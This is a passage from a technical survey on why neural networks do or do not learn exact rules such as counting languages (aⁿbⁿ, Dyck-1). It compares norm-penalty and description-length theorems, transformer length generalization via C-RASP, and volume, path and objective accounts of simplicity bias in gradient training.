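The formula is a limit for long programs and can be far off even for fairly long ones. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000. If the program is stored in a b-by-b matrix, Musat's circuit for reading it can need up to 11b + 10 weights in addition to those in the matrix. By this count, the total is lowest when b is near 4,000, at about 160,000 weights, excluding the interpreter. The program for aⁿbⁿ is very short, so the interpreter would have more weights than the part of the network that stores the rule.

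The theorem also does not guarantee that the golden aⁿbⁿ network ranks above a rival that counts correctly to 21 and then always predicts b. Their shortest programs differ by only a few bits, and the relative error can be larger than that difference. This guarantee is weaker than the one for Shaw and colleagues' codes, which come within an additive constant of the best.

Musat also has a theorem about fitting data, in which the objective is the code length of the data in bits plus λ·Σ|w|^p. Let C be the lowest total of program length and data length that any computable function achieves. If λ grows like δ^(−p)·log₂ C, the ratio of the total for the function that minimizes the objective to C approaches 1. The theorem requires a global minimum over all architectures and weights, and it requires the complexity of the best explanation to grow without limit as data accumulate. When all the data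 come from one fixed language such as aⁿbⁿ, the best explanation eventually becomes the true rule, which has a program of fixed length, so the theorem does not cover the experiments on golden networks.

The revision also shows that the link between norm and program length, which holds for the network with the smallest norm, does not carry over to networks with independently drawn weights. Suppose we draw the weights of larger and larger networks independently, using one distribution for each network size. If the expected number of nonzero weights approaches a finite limit, the probability that the network ever halts or outputs anything goes to zero. If that number grows without limit, the norm almost certainly exceeds any fixed bound.

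### A learner that sees ever longer strings

Huang and colleagues study causal transformers, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Their learner works through the context lengths n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each n, it knows the target function's exact output on every string of up to n/2 symbols. It considers only transformers that reproduce all these outputs and chooses one whose regularizer is within 1/n of the lowest possible value. The regularizer adds up:

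- the number of layers and attention heads
- the number of bits of precision in the weights and the attention computation
- the largest rank of any value matrix (the matrices that determine what attention copies)
- the largest norms of the weight matrices, embeddings and biases
- the squared strength of attention that depends on position alone, summed over all distances in the context

The last term penalizes attention over distances that never occur in training. Two positions in a string of n/2 symbols are always less than n/2 apart, so the data do not constrain attention over longer distances. For example, a transformer could attend to a position 80 steps back without making any error on strings of 50 symbols. With the penalty, such attention raises the score without improving the fit. Standard training has no such term, although Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary random starting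 weights tend to keep its value small in wide networks.

Their main theorem involves a Limit Transformer, a mathematical object that handles inputs of all lengths with one finite set of parameters. Position may affect it only through a repeating pattern or distances up to a fixed limit. A function has such a Limit Transformer if and only if the learner's regularizer stays bounded and, from some context length N₀ onward, every transformer the learner chooses is correct up to its full context length, which is twice the length of the longest training strings.

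The proof works by eliminating wrong algorithms. If the Limit Transformer exists, at every n there is a correct transformer whose regularizer is below some fixed bound, so the learner never has to choose one with a regularizer much above it. Only finitely many algorithms satisfy this bound, because it limits depth, precision and the distances over which position matters. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some string, and the learner discards it once the training strings are long enough to include that string. After finitely many eliminations, only correct algorithms remain.

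### Counting is covered, but remembering one letter is not

Huang and colleagues use C-RASP to find out which functions have Limit Transformers. C-RASP is a small programming language that can count the earlier positions meeting some condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. A C-RASP program for aⁿbⁿ counts the a's, the b's, and the a's that come after a b. It accepts if the first two counts are equal and the third is 0. A program for Dyck-1 counts the positions at which the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. It accepts if there are none and the final totals are equal. Every language with a C-RASP program has a Limit Transformer, so the theorem applies to it.

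There is no C-RASP program for parity or for the language of strings whose last letter other than c is an a, which a single tanh unit recognized with room for error. The guarantee for transformers therefore excludes a language that recurrent networks can recognize robustly, though it covers counting, which recurrent networks have trouble doing exactly. Copying arbitrary strings and adding n-digit numbers do not even have Limit Transformers. A Limit Transformer can pass only about log N bits from the first half of a string of 2N symbols to the second, which is enough to transmit a count but not to copy an arbitrary string.

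Huang and colleagues tested which tasks transformers generalize on under ordinary training. They trained the networks with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They chose settings by performance on lengths up to 100, so only the results on the longest inputs are independent of that choice. The tasks were eight algorithmic problems and 17 regular languages. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages. The networks generalized on those 13 and failed on the other four, for which no program exists. The results on the algorithmic tasks also matched the predictions.

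These results support C-RASP as a predictor of success, but they are not evidence about the regularizer, because the training runs did not use it. Testing at three times the training length is also lenient by the standards of the golden networks. The LSTMs trained on Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 brackets typically made their first mistake after position 900, so a test at 150 would have missed most of their errors.

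Later work has extended the predictions. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a polynomial-time test of whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, accuracy on languages with no such program collapsed when inputs were longer than those in training. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) applies the framework to copying and retrieval. When a symbol occurs several times, a C-RASP program with positional operations can find what follows its first occurrence, but not what follows its last. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) extends the guarantee to a version of C-RASP that allows alphabets of unlimited size. All these guarantees assume an idealized learner that trains on ever longer inputs, as *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains.

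### How long the training strings must be

The theorem does not specify how large N₀ is. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no computable function of program size gives a training-string length sufficient to distinguish any two C-RASP programs of that size with two layers.

The proof uses equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. For any such equation, some C-RASP program accepts a string only if the counts of its different symbols solve the equation. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string. If the smallest solution is enormous, the program can't be distinguished from one that rejects everything until the strings are long enough to contain that solution. A computable limit on the length would therefore let an algorithm decide whether any given equation has a solution, which is known to be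 impossible.

For fixed-precision transformers, training strings of length exponential in the program's size are enough for length generalization, and in the worst case they are necessary. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows that the required length becomes polynomial if it is measured after compressing repeated blocks, but the number of examples remains exponential. These limits apply even to a learner that has every example up to the given length and optimizes perfectly.

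### What separates the theorems from the L1 and L2 experiments

The theorems and the LSTM experiment differ in several ways at once.

| | Musat | Huang and colleagues | Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the rule | the function itself, at all lengths | exact outputs on all strings up to n/2 | 950 sampled strings |
| Fit | exact in the main theorem | exact | traded against the penalty |
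| Penalty | Σ\|w\|^p at fixed precision | precision, size, norms and distant attention | L1 or L2 |
| Networks compared | all looped transformers that compute the function | all transformers in the class that fit | one golden LSTM, one trained LSTM and their neighbours |

Requiring an exact fit can change which network a norm penalty selects, and the single ReLU cell provides a simple proof. Suppose that its output is its state clipped to the range from 0 to 1, and that this must equal 1 while a bracket is open and 0 otherwise. Each opening bracket adds a, each closing bracket subtracts d, and U is the recurrent weight. The strings `()` and `(()` then require

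a ≥ 1, d ≥ aU and aU(1 + U) − d ≥ 1.

The last two conditions give aU² ≥ 1. For positive U, this means that

a² + d² + U² ≥ a² + a²U² + U² ≥ a² + a + 1/a ≥ 3.

The sum equals 3 only if a = d = U = 1, which gives the exact counter. If U is negative, a must be above 2.6, which makes the sum larger. L1 has the same minimum, so both penalties select the exact counter among all the cells that fit these two strings exactly.

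If the penalty is instead added to the loss, the exact counter is no longer optimal, as with El-Naggar's clipped linear counter. With squared error on the prefixes `(`, `()`, `((` and `(()` and an L2 penalty with λ = 0.01, the minimum moves to about a = 0.990, d = 0.961 and U = 0.990. After nine opening and eight closing brackets, this cell's state is 0.48, below the threshold of ½, although one bracket is still open. With a smaller λ, the minimum is closer to the exact weights but never reaches them.

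Requiring the best possible fit would not help with next-symbol prediction from a sample, because a network that stops counting at the longest training string can fit the sample better than the golden network. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their learner the true outputs. The exact-fit requirement would also have excluded the all-zero LSTM that beat both the golden and the trained LSTMs under L1 and L2.

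Fixed precision makes the proof by elimination work for L1 and L2. If a network has a fixed size and its weights lie on a fixed grid, only finitely many settings of the weights have a norm below that of the golden network. Once the training strings are long enough to rule out the incorrect settings, a learner that minimizes the norm among exact fits therefore finds a network that is correct at every length. This holds however large the golden network's weights are, as long as they lie on the grid.

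But the golden LSTM of Lan and colleagues lost because its weights are large, not because of their precision. Rounding all 108 weights of an LSTM to hundredths changes its L1 sum by at most 0.54, while the golden and trained LSTMs' sums differ by more than 2,000.

Those weights belong to one golden network, whereas the theorems concern the lowest score in a class. That every exact LSTM counter must score worse than the trained one has not been proved. To count exactly in 32-bit arithmetic, the counter's forget gate needs an input of about 17, which is the sum of two biases and a weight for the current symbol. Two biases of 6.8 each and weights of 3.4 for both a and b are enough, and their squares add up to 116. The squares of all the trained LSTM's weights add up to about 420. To stay within that total, the squares of an exact counter's other weights could add up to at most about 304, and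 no one appears to have shown whether this is possible.

The theorems' architectures also avoid the penalty for saturation. If a transformer attends equally to all N symbols, one unmatched *a* changes the average by only 1/N. Huang and colleagues allow step functions, which turn any positive difference into 1, however small, and their regularizer does not penalize this steepness. An LSTM has to approximate a step with a sigmoid, which takes large weights. This difference plausibly explains much of the disagreement, but that remains a conjecture until someone compares exact and trained LSTMs whose gates are true step functions.

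## What the results imply for simplicity-bias explanations of gradient training

Neural networks often generalize well even when they have enough weights to memorize their training data. A common explanation is that training has a simplicity bias, meaning that it tends to find simple functions among those that fit the data. The golden-network results look like evidence against this, since training repeatedly missed rules that take one line to state. But the name "simplicity bias" covers at least four claims:

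- The objective claim: the training objective is lowest at a simple function.
- The path claim: from ordinary starting weights, gradient descent moves towards simple functions.
- The volume claim: simple functions take up more of the space of possible weights, so most weights that fit the data compute simple functions.
- The code claim: the network that training finds has a short description.

Scoring a golden network against a rival tests the objective claim, which mostly failed for cross-entropy, both alone and with the L1 and L2 penalties tested. Abudy and colleagues tested the same claim locally by starting gradient descent at golden weights. Such a run shows whether the golden network is a minimum, but not where training from ordinary weights would lead. The randomly initialized runs of Lan and colleagues and of El-Naggar and colleagues bear on the path claim, and none of the networks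 they examined counted exactly. The evidence on the code claim is thin. The best trained LSTM had a longer description than the golden one, but nobody tried rounding to shorten the trained network's description. None of these experiments measured volume.

### How often random weights compute a simple function

The main evidence for the volume claim comes from Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. They studied functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a table of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ tables, or about 3 · 10³⁸. They drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten layers of 40 tanh units and recorded which table each draw produced. They measured a table's complexity K with a Lempel–Ziv score, which is low when later parts of the table repeat earlier ones.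 The probability P(f) of drawing a function f fell roughly exponentially with its complexity:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants.

How fast P(f) falls with complexity K matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. This nearly happened when the random weights had a spread of σ_w = 1. With σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so much more numerous that almost every random network computed a complex one.

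Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors and tested them on the other 64. About 2 · 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. On simple targets, networks that started with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those that started with σ_w = 8. Both did badly on very complex targets. Larger σ_w also increased the error on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10.

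Changing σ_w changes where training starts as well as the volumes, so this comparison alone cannot separate the volume claim from the path claim. Another test comes closer, in which Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex the functions found by training would be. A function with error rate ε fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, and they multiplied this by the probability of each complexity level under random weights. The predictions matched the main trends across different targets and training-set sizes. They conclude that volume explains why such networks generalize at all, but allow that gradient descent may add useful biases of its own.

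The formula for P(f) is an upper limit, so it rules out complex functions with a large volume but allows simple functions with a very small one. Every function in the study is a table with 128 entries, so no input is longer than those in training.

### An exact counter has no volume

On a finite set of inputs, any function that a network computes with some margin occupies a positive volume of weight space, because a small enough change in the weights leaves every output on the correct side of the threshold. With infinitely many inputs, the size of the allowed change can shrink to zero as the inputs get longer.

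If an opening bracket adds 1 and the threshold is ½, the single ReLU cell counts brackets exactly only if its recurrent weight U is 1 and a closing bracket subtracts exactly 1. This solution is a single point in the plane of the two remaining weights, so it has no area, but its description is short under the fraction code of Lan and colleagues.

The cells that are right up to some length do have an area, and it is possible to work out how fast it shrinks. Let U = 1 + ε, and let a closing bracket subtract 1 + δ. After n opening and n closing brackets, the state is off by about

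εn² − δn.

The error has to stay below ½ on this string and on every other string of up to N brackets. The permitted range of δ therefore shrinks as 1/N, that of ε as 1/N², and the area of the permitted region as 1/N³. Any smooth distribution of starting weights is nearly constant over such a small region, so the probability of drawing one of these cells also shrinks as 1/N³.

A pure volume bias thus makes a definite prediction for long strings. Suppose that someone draws cells at random and keeps those that are right on every string of up to 50 brackets. About half of them will fail on some string of 64 brackets or fewer. One in eight will be right up to 100 brackets and one in 8,000 up to 1,000, but none will be right at every length. (With 32-bit numbers the probability of an exact counter is not quite zero. If U comes from a standard normal distribution, it equals 1 about once in 50 million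 draws, and the closing step has to match as well.)

The networks that El-Naggar and colleagues trained also failed on long strings, as expected under a volume bias. But the training loss was lowest at weights other than the exact ones, which would produce the same failures. Their results are therefore compatible with a volume bias but are not evidence for it.

Volume is also a kind of description length, because specifying a region that has probability P under the starting distribution takes −log₂ P bits. By this measure, extending correct counting from 50 brackets to 1,000 adds only about 13 bits, but extending it to every length takes infinitely many. The fraction code needs only finitely many bits for exact counting because it assigns a positive probability to each simple fraction, whereas a smooth distribution assigns zero to every single value. The mixture prior of Shaw and colleagues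 can imitate the fraction code if it has a narrow peak at the value the counter needs.

For recurrent networks, a volume bias therefore separates languages by the kind of memory they need, which has little to do with how long their rules are. If a network can store its state in attractors, a whole region of weights gives correct outputs for strings of every length. Training that samples such regions in proportion to their volume could find exact solutions for many regular languages, but would still miss exact ReLU counters.

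### Short rules that random transformers miss

In transformers, the rules with no volume are different ones. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, point out that parity has simple programs, valid at every length, in several formal languages that describe what transformers can compute. They then prove that transformers computing parity are brittle. Their measure is the average squared change in the output when the weights move a small distance ρ in a random direction. If the outputs are 1 and −1, then for long enough strings this change is at least

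(average sensitivity)/n − a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width,

even as ρ goes to zero. For parity the first term is 1, which is also the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. On long strings, then, even a tiny random step can destroy the answer.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* replaces this average with a count of the strings whose answer changing one bit cannot flip. It proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely has at least polynomially many such strings at every sufficiently large length. Parity has none, and neither does FIRST, which returns the first bit of the string, because changing that bit always changes the answer. FIRST is about as simple as a rule can be, yet the weights that compute it at all lengths have zero volume. Majority has exponentially many such strings, so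 the theorem does not rule out a positive volume for it. The paper conjectures that majority does have a positive volume, partly because transformers learned it reliably in its experiments.

However, zero volume at unlimited length is a poor guide to what transformers can learn at ordinary lengths. Hahn and Rofin note that transformers learn FIRST well in practice. A volume argument about a particular experiment has to use the volume at that experiment's input lengths, and the theorem doesn't estimate how quickly the volume of FIRST shrinks as length grows.

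### Where gradient descent leads

A solution with no volume can still be the one that gradient descent reaches. Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation*, proved a result of this kind for linear recurrent networks, which update a state vector s and read an output from it:

s_{t+1} = A·s_t + B·x_{t+1}, output = C·s_t

An input affects the output j steps later by the factor C·A^j·B. In this task the correct output is a multiple w* of the latest input, so CB should equal w* and all later factors should be zero. Training on sequences of length k constrains only the first k factors. If the state has d ≥ k dimensions, some networks fit these factors perfectly but fail on longer sequences. For example, A can pass each input around a ring of d positions, so that it reappears in the output after d steps.

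Gradient descent avoids the ring if it starts from symmetric weights, with A equal to its transpose and B equal to the transpose of C. The updates preserve this symmetry. In suitable coordinates, the factor at delay j is then

Σ uᵢ²·λᵢ^j

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of A and the uᵢ are the components of B. If k is at least 3, a perfect fit requires this sum to be zero at j = 2. All its terms are then squares, so each of them must be zero, and the factors at all longer delays vanish too. The loss is zero for the ring and for the correct solution alike, so the preference comes entirely from the starting weights and the updates.

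The proof applies only when the loss reaches exactly zero. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues give examples of symmetric networks with arbitrarily small loss whose errors double at every step. One such network has a loss of about 0.00001 on sequences of length 3, but its factor at a delay of 20 is about 1,000 when it should be zero. In their experiments, linear networks, LSTMs and GRUs with 30-dimensional states extrapolated from sequences of length 5 to length 15, even when the starting weights were ordinary asymmetric ones. Adding wrong labels for later steps produced networks that fitted the short sequences but failed on longer ones. However, a test at three times the training length would not reveal a slow drift.

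*Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* (Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues, 2022) extended the theorem to tasks that require memory. The extension assumes that another linear network with a symmetric transition matrix generates the labels, that both networks have B equal to the transpose of C, and that training takes infinitely small steps. If training reaches zero loss on sequences longer than twice the dimension of the generating network's state, the trained network gives correct outputs at every length, however large its own state is.

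Their theorem covers an exact counter. Let the inputs be random values of 1 and −1, and let the target be their sum. The factor at every delay should then be 1. Training on sequences of length 3 fixes the first three factors:

Σ uᵢ² = 1, Σ uᵢ²·λᵢ = 1 and Σ uᵢ²·λᵢ² = 1.

Adding the first and third and subtracting twice the second gives Σ uᵢ²·(λᵢ − 1)² = 0. Every eigenvalue that affects the output is therefore exactly 1, and the network counts correctly at every length. Such weights have zero volume, but they are the only possible endpoint for this path once the loss is zero. The difference comes from the label, which here is the count itself. The golden-network experiments used next symbols or yes-or-no answers as labels, and these reveal much less about the count.

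Gradient descent does not have this helpful bias in every setting. *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs* (2021) proves that in extremely wide linear networks, gradient descent favours short memory unless the number of training steps grows exponentially with the delay. That would work against learning a counter, which must give every past symbol the same weight. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues see no formal contradiction, because the assumptions differ, but a path bias found at one width may not hold at another.

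### Is it only incomplete optimization?

Abudy and colleagues cite Mingard's and Cohen-Karlik's work as examples of the view that gradient descent is biased towards generalization. They reply that gradient descent's successes "may simply result from imperfect optimization", since fully minimizing cross-entropy would have produced a completely overfitted network.

Incomplete optimization doesn't explain why the linear networks generalize, so it can't be a general explanation. Their loss reaches zero, as does the ring network's, and they generalize because of which minimum they reach. The parity networks of van Rossem and Saxe are similar, since the training loss hardly distinguished the finite machine from the memorizing tree. In classification, cross-entropy usually has no minimum at finite weights once all the answers are right, so optimization stays incomplete whether or not the network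 generalizes.

The reply of Abudy and colleagues is much stronger for the task they studied, next-symbol prediction from a finite sample. In that task the network at the minimum does overfit, and stopping training early raised the accuracy of the best unpenalized LSTM in the study by Lan and colleagues.

The function a network learns depends on its architecture, starting weights, update rule and stopping time as well as its objective. If together these reliably lead to the general solution, the network generalizes, whether or not the objective ranks that solution first. Because the goal is correct behaviour on new strings rather than the lowest loss, this outcome is not a failure of optimization.

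It is still useful in practice to have the preference in the objective, because a bias in the training path can disappear when someone changes the width, the optimizer or the length of training, whereas the minimum of an objective does not depend on how one searches for it. Also, nobody has yet shown that ordinary next-symbol training on counting languages has a path bias strong enough to produce an exact counter.

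### How the preferred function changes with more data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat trained networks as if they minimized a two-part description length. In their theory, a learner with N examples picks the predictor p with the lowest value of

L(p) + N·D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example that it needs compared with the true probabilities. The first term is fixed and the second grows with the data, as in the Dyck-2 calculation, so the learner should switch to more accurate and more complex predictors as N increases.

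They tested this on images of handwritten digits, with the task of telling small digits from large ones. Each image also had a colour that partly predicted the answer and a small watermark from a bank of patterns. In one setting, networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on the digit's shape when there were more. In the other, they relied on shape with less data and moved to the watermarks with more, because the watermarks were more predictive but took many examples to memorize. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. More data therefore made the networks more robust in the first setting and less robust in the second, where they would make errors if the link between watermark and label changed.

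This is good evidence that a trade-off between a fixed term and a growing one describes which features networks use, but weaker evidence that trained networks have short codes. Marty and colleagues estimated L(p) by training a network on data in which only one feature was informative and adding up its excess loss until it had learned the feature. By this measure, a predictor is simple if a network learns it from few examples. Their result therefore links how quickly networks learn each feature alone to which feature they use when several are available. An exact counter could have a short code and still be complex by this measure.

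In the golden-network tasks the true rule is also the most accurate predictor, so more data can only help it. But the objective may favour a simpler rival until the training set is extremely large. Suppose the rule for aⁿbⁿ takes 10 more bits to encode than a rival that fails from n = 73 onward, and the rival needs 33 extra bits for each string it gets wrong. Such strings are so rare that the two tie only at around 60 billion training strings.

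### What an appeal to Occam's razor can justify

Even if training favours simple functions, a further argument is needed to show that they will generalize. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) contend that this argument is missing. A theorem in classical learning theory guarantees that if a class of functions is limited enough in what it can fit, then given enough data, every member's training error is close to its true error. This guarantee depends on the size and flexibility of the class, so it is the same for a small class of very complicated functions as for a small class of simple ones. Recent explanations of deep learning, including that of Mingard and colleagues, appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual function that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for this kind of simplicity, which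 also depends on the language used to describe the function.

A description-length objective is easier to justify. The bound that Yang, Li and colleagues start from limits any rule's error in terms of its code length, and Sterkenburg and colleagues treat a bound of this type as an instance of the classical trade-off between fit and complexity. But the bound holds for every code fixed before seeing the data, including one that gives a leaky counter the shortest codeword. It is useful only if a rule that fits the data happens to be short in the chosen code.

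In the studies of formal languages, the researchers supplied the missing assumption themselves by choosing both the languages and a code in which the rules of those languages are short. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss the possibility that datasets contain simple patterns partly because of how people construct them, and these tasks are an extreme case. The success of description length on them is evidence that the method works when its assumption is true. Whether the assumption holds for other data has to be tested separately.

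Mingard and colleagues suggest a link to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that predicts by averaging over all predictors that a computer could approximate in a certain sense, giving larger weights to those with shorter programs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that this method provides a foundation for Occam's razor. If such an average gives a predictor the weight w, the average's total loss on any sequence exceeds that predictor's by at most −log₂ w bits. Giving the golden aⁿbⁿ network a weight of 2⁻¹³⁹, in line with its 139-bit code, limits the excess to 139 bits however long the sequence is. The proof requires only that the weight be positive, so the bound also holds for weights that have nothing to do with simplicity.

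Sterkenburg raises two further problems. For any particular sequence, changing the reference machine can add an arbitrarily large constant to program lengths. Also, no computable method can succeed on every computable sequence, because for any such method one can construct a computable sequence whose next bit is always one the method considers no more likely than the other.

Under a smooth distribution over ReLU cells, an exact counter has zero volume, so the constant bound does not apply. But the cells that are right on all strings of up to N brackets have a combined volume proportional to 1/N³. An average over all cells, each of which assigns probability 1 to its answers, therefore loses at most 3·log₂ N bits plus a constant on the labels of those strings, however many there are. This guarantee does not cover gradient training, which ends with a single cell. If training picks that cell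 by volume, the cell will almost certainly miscount once the strings are long enough.
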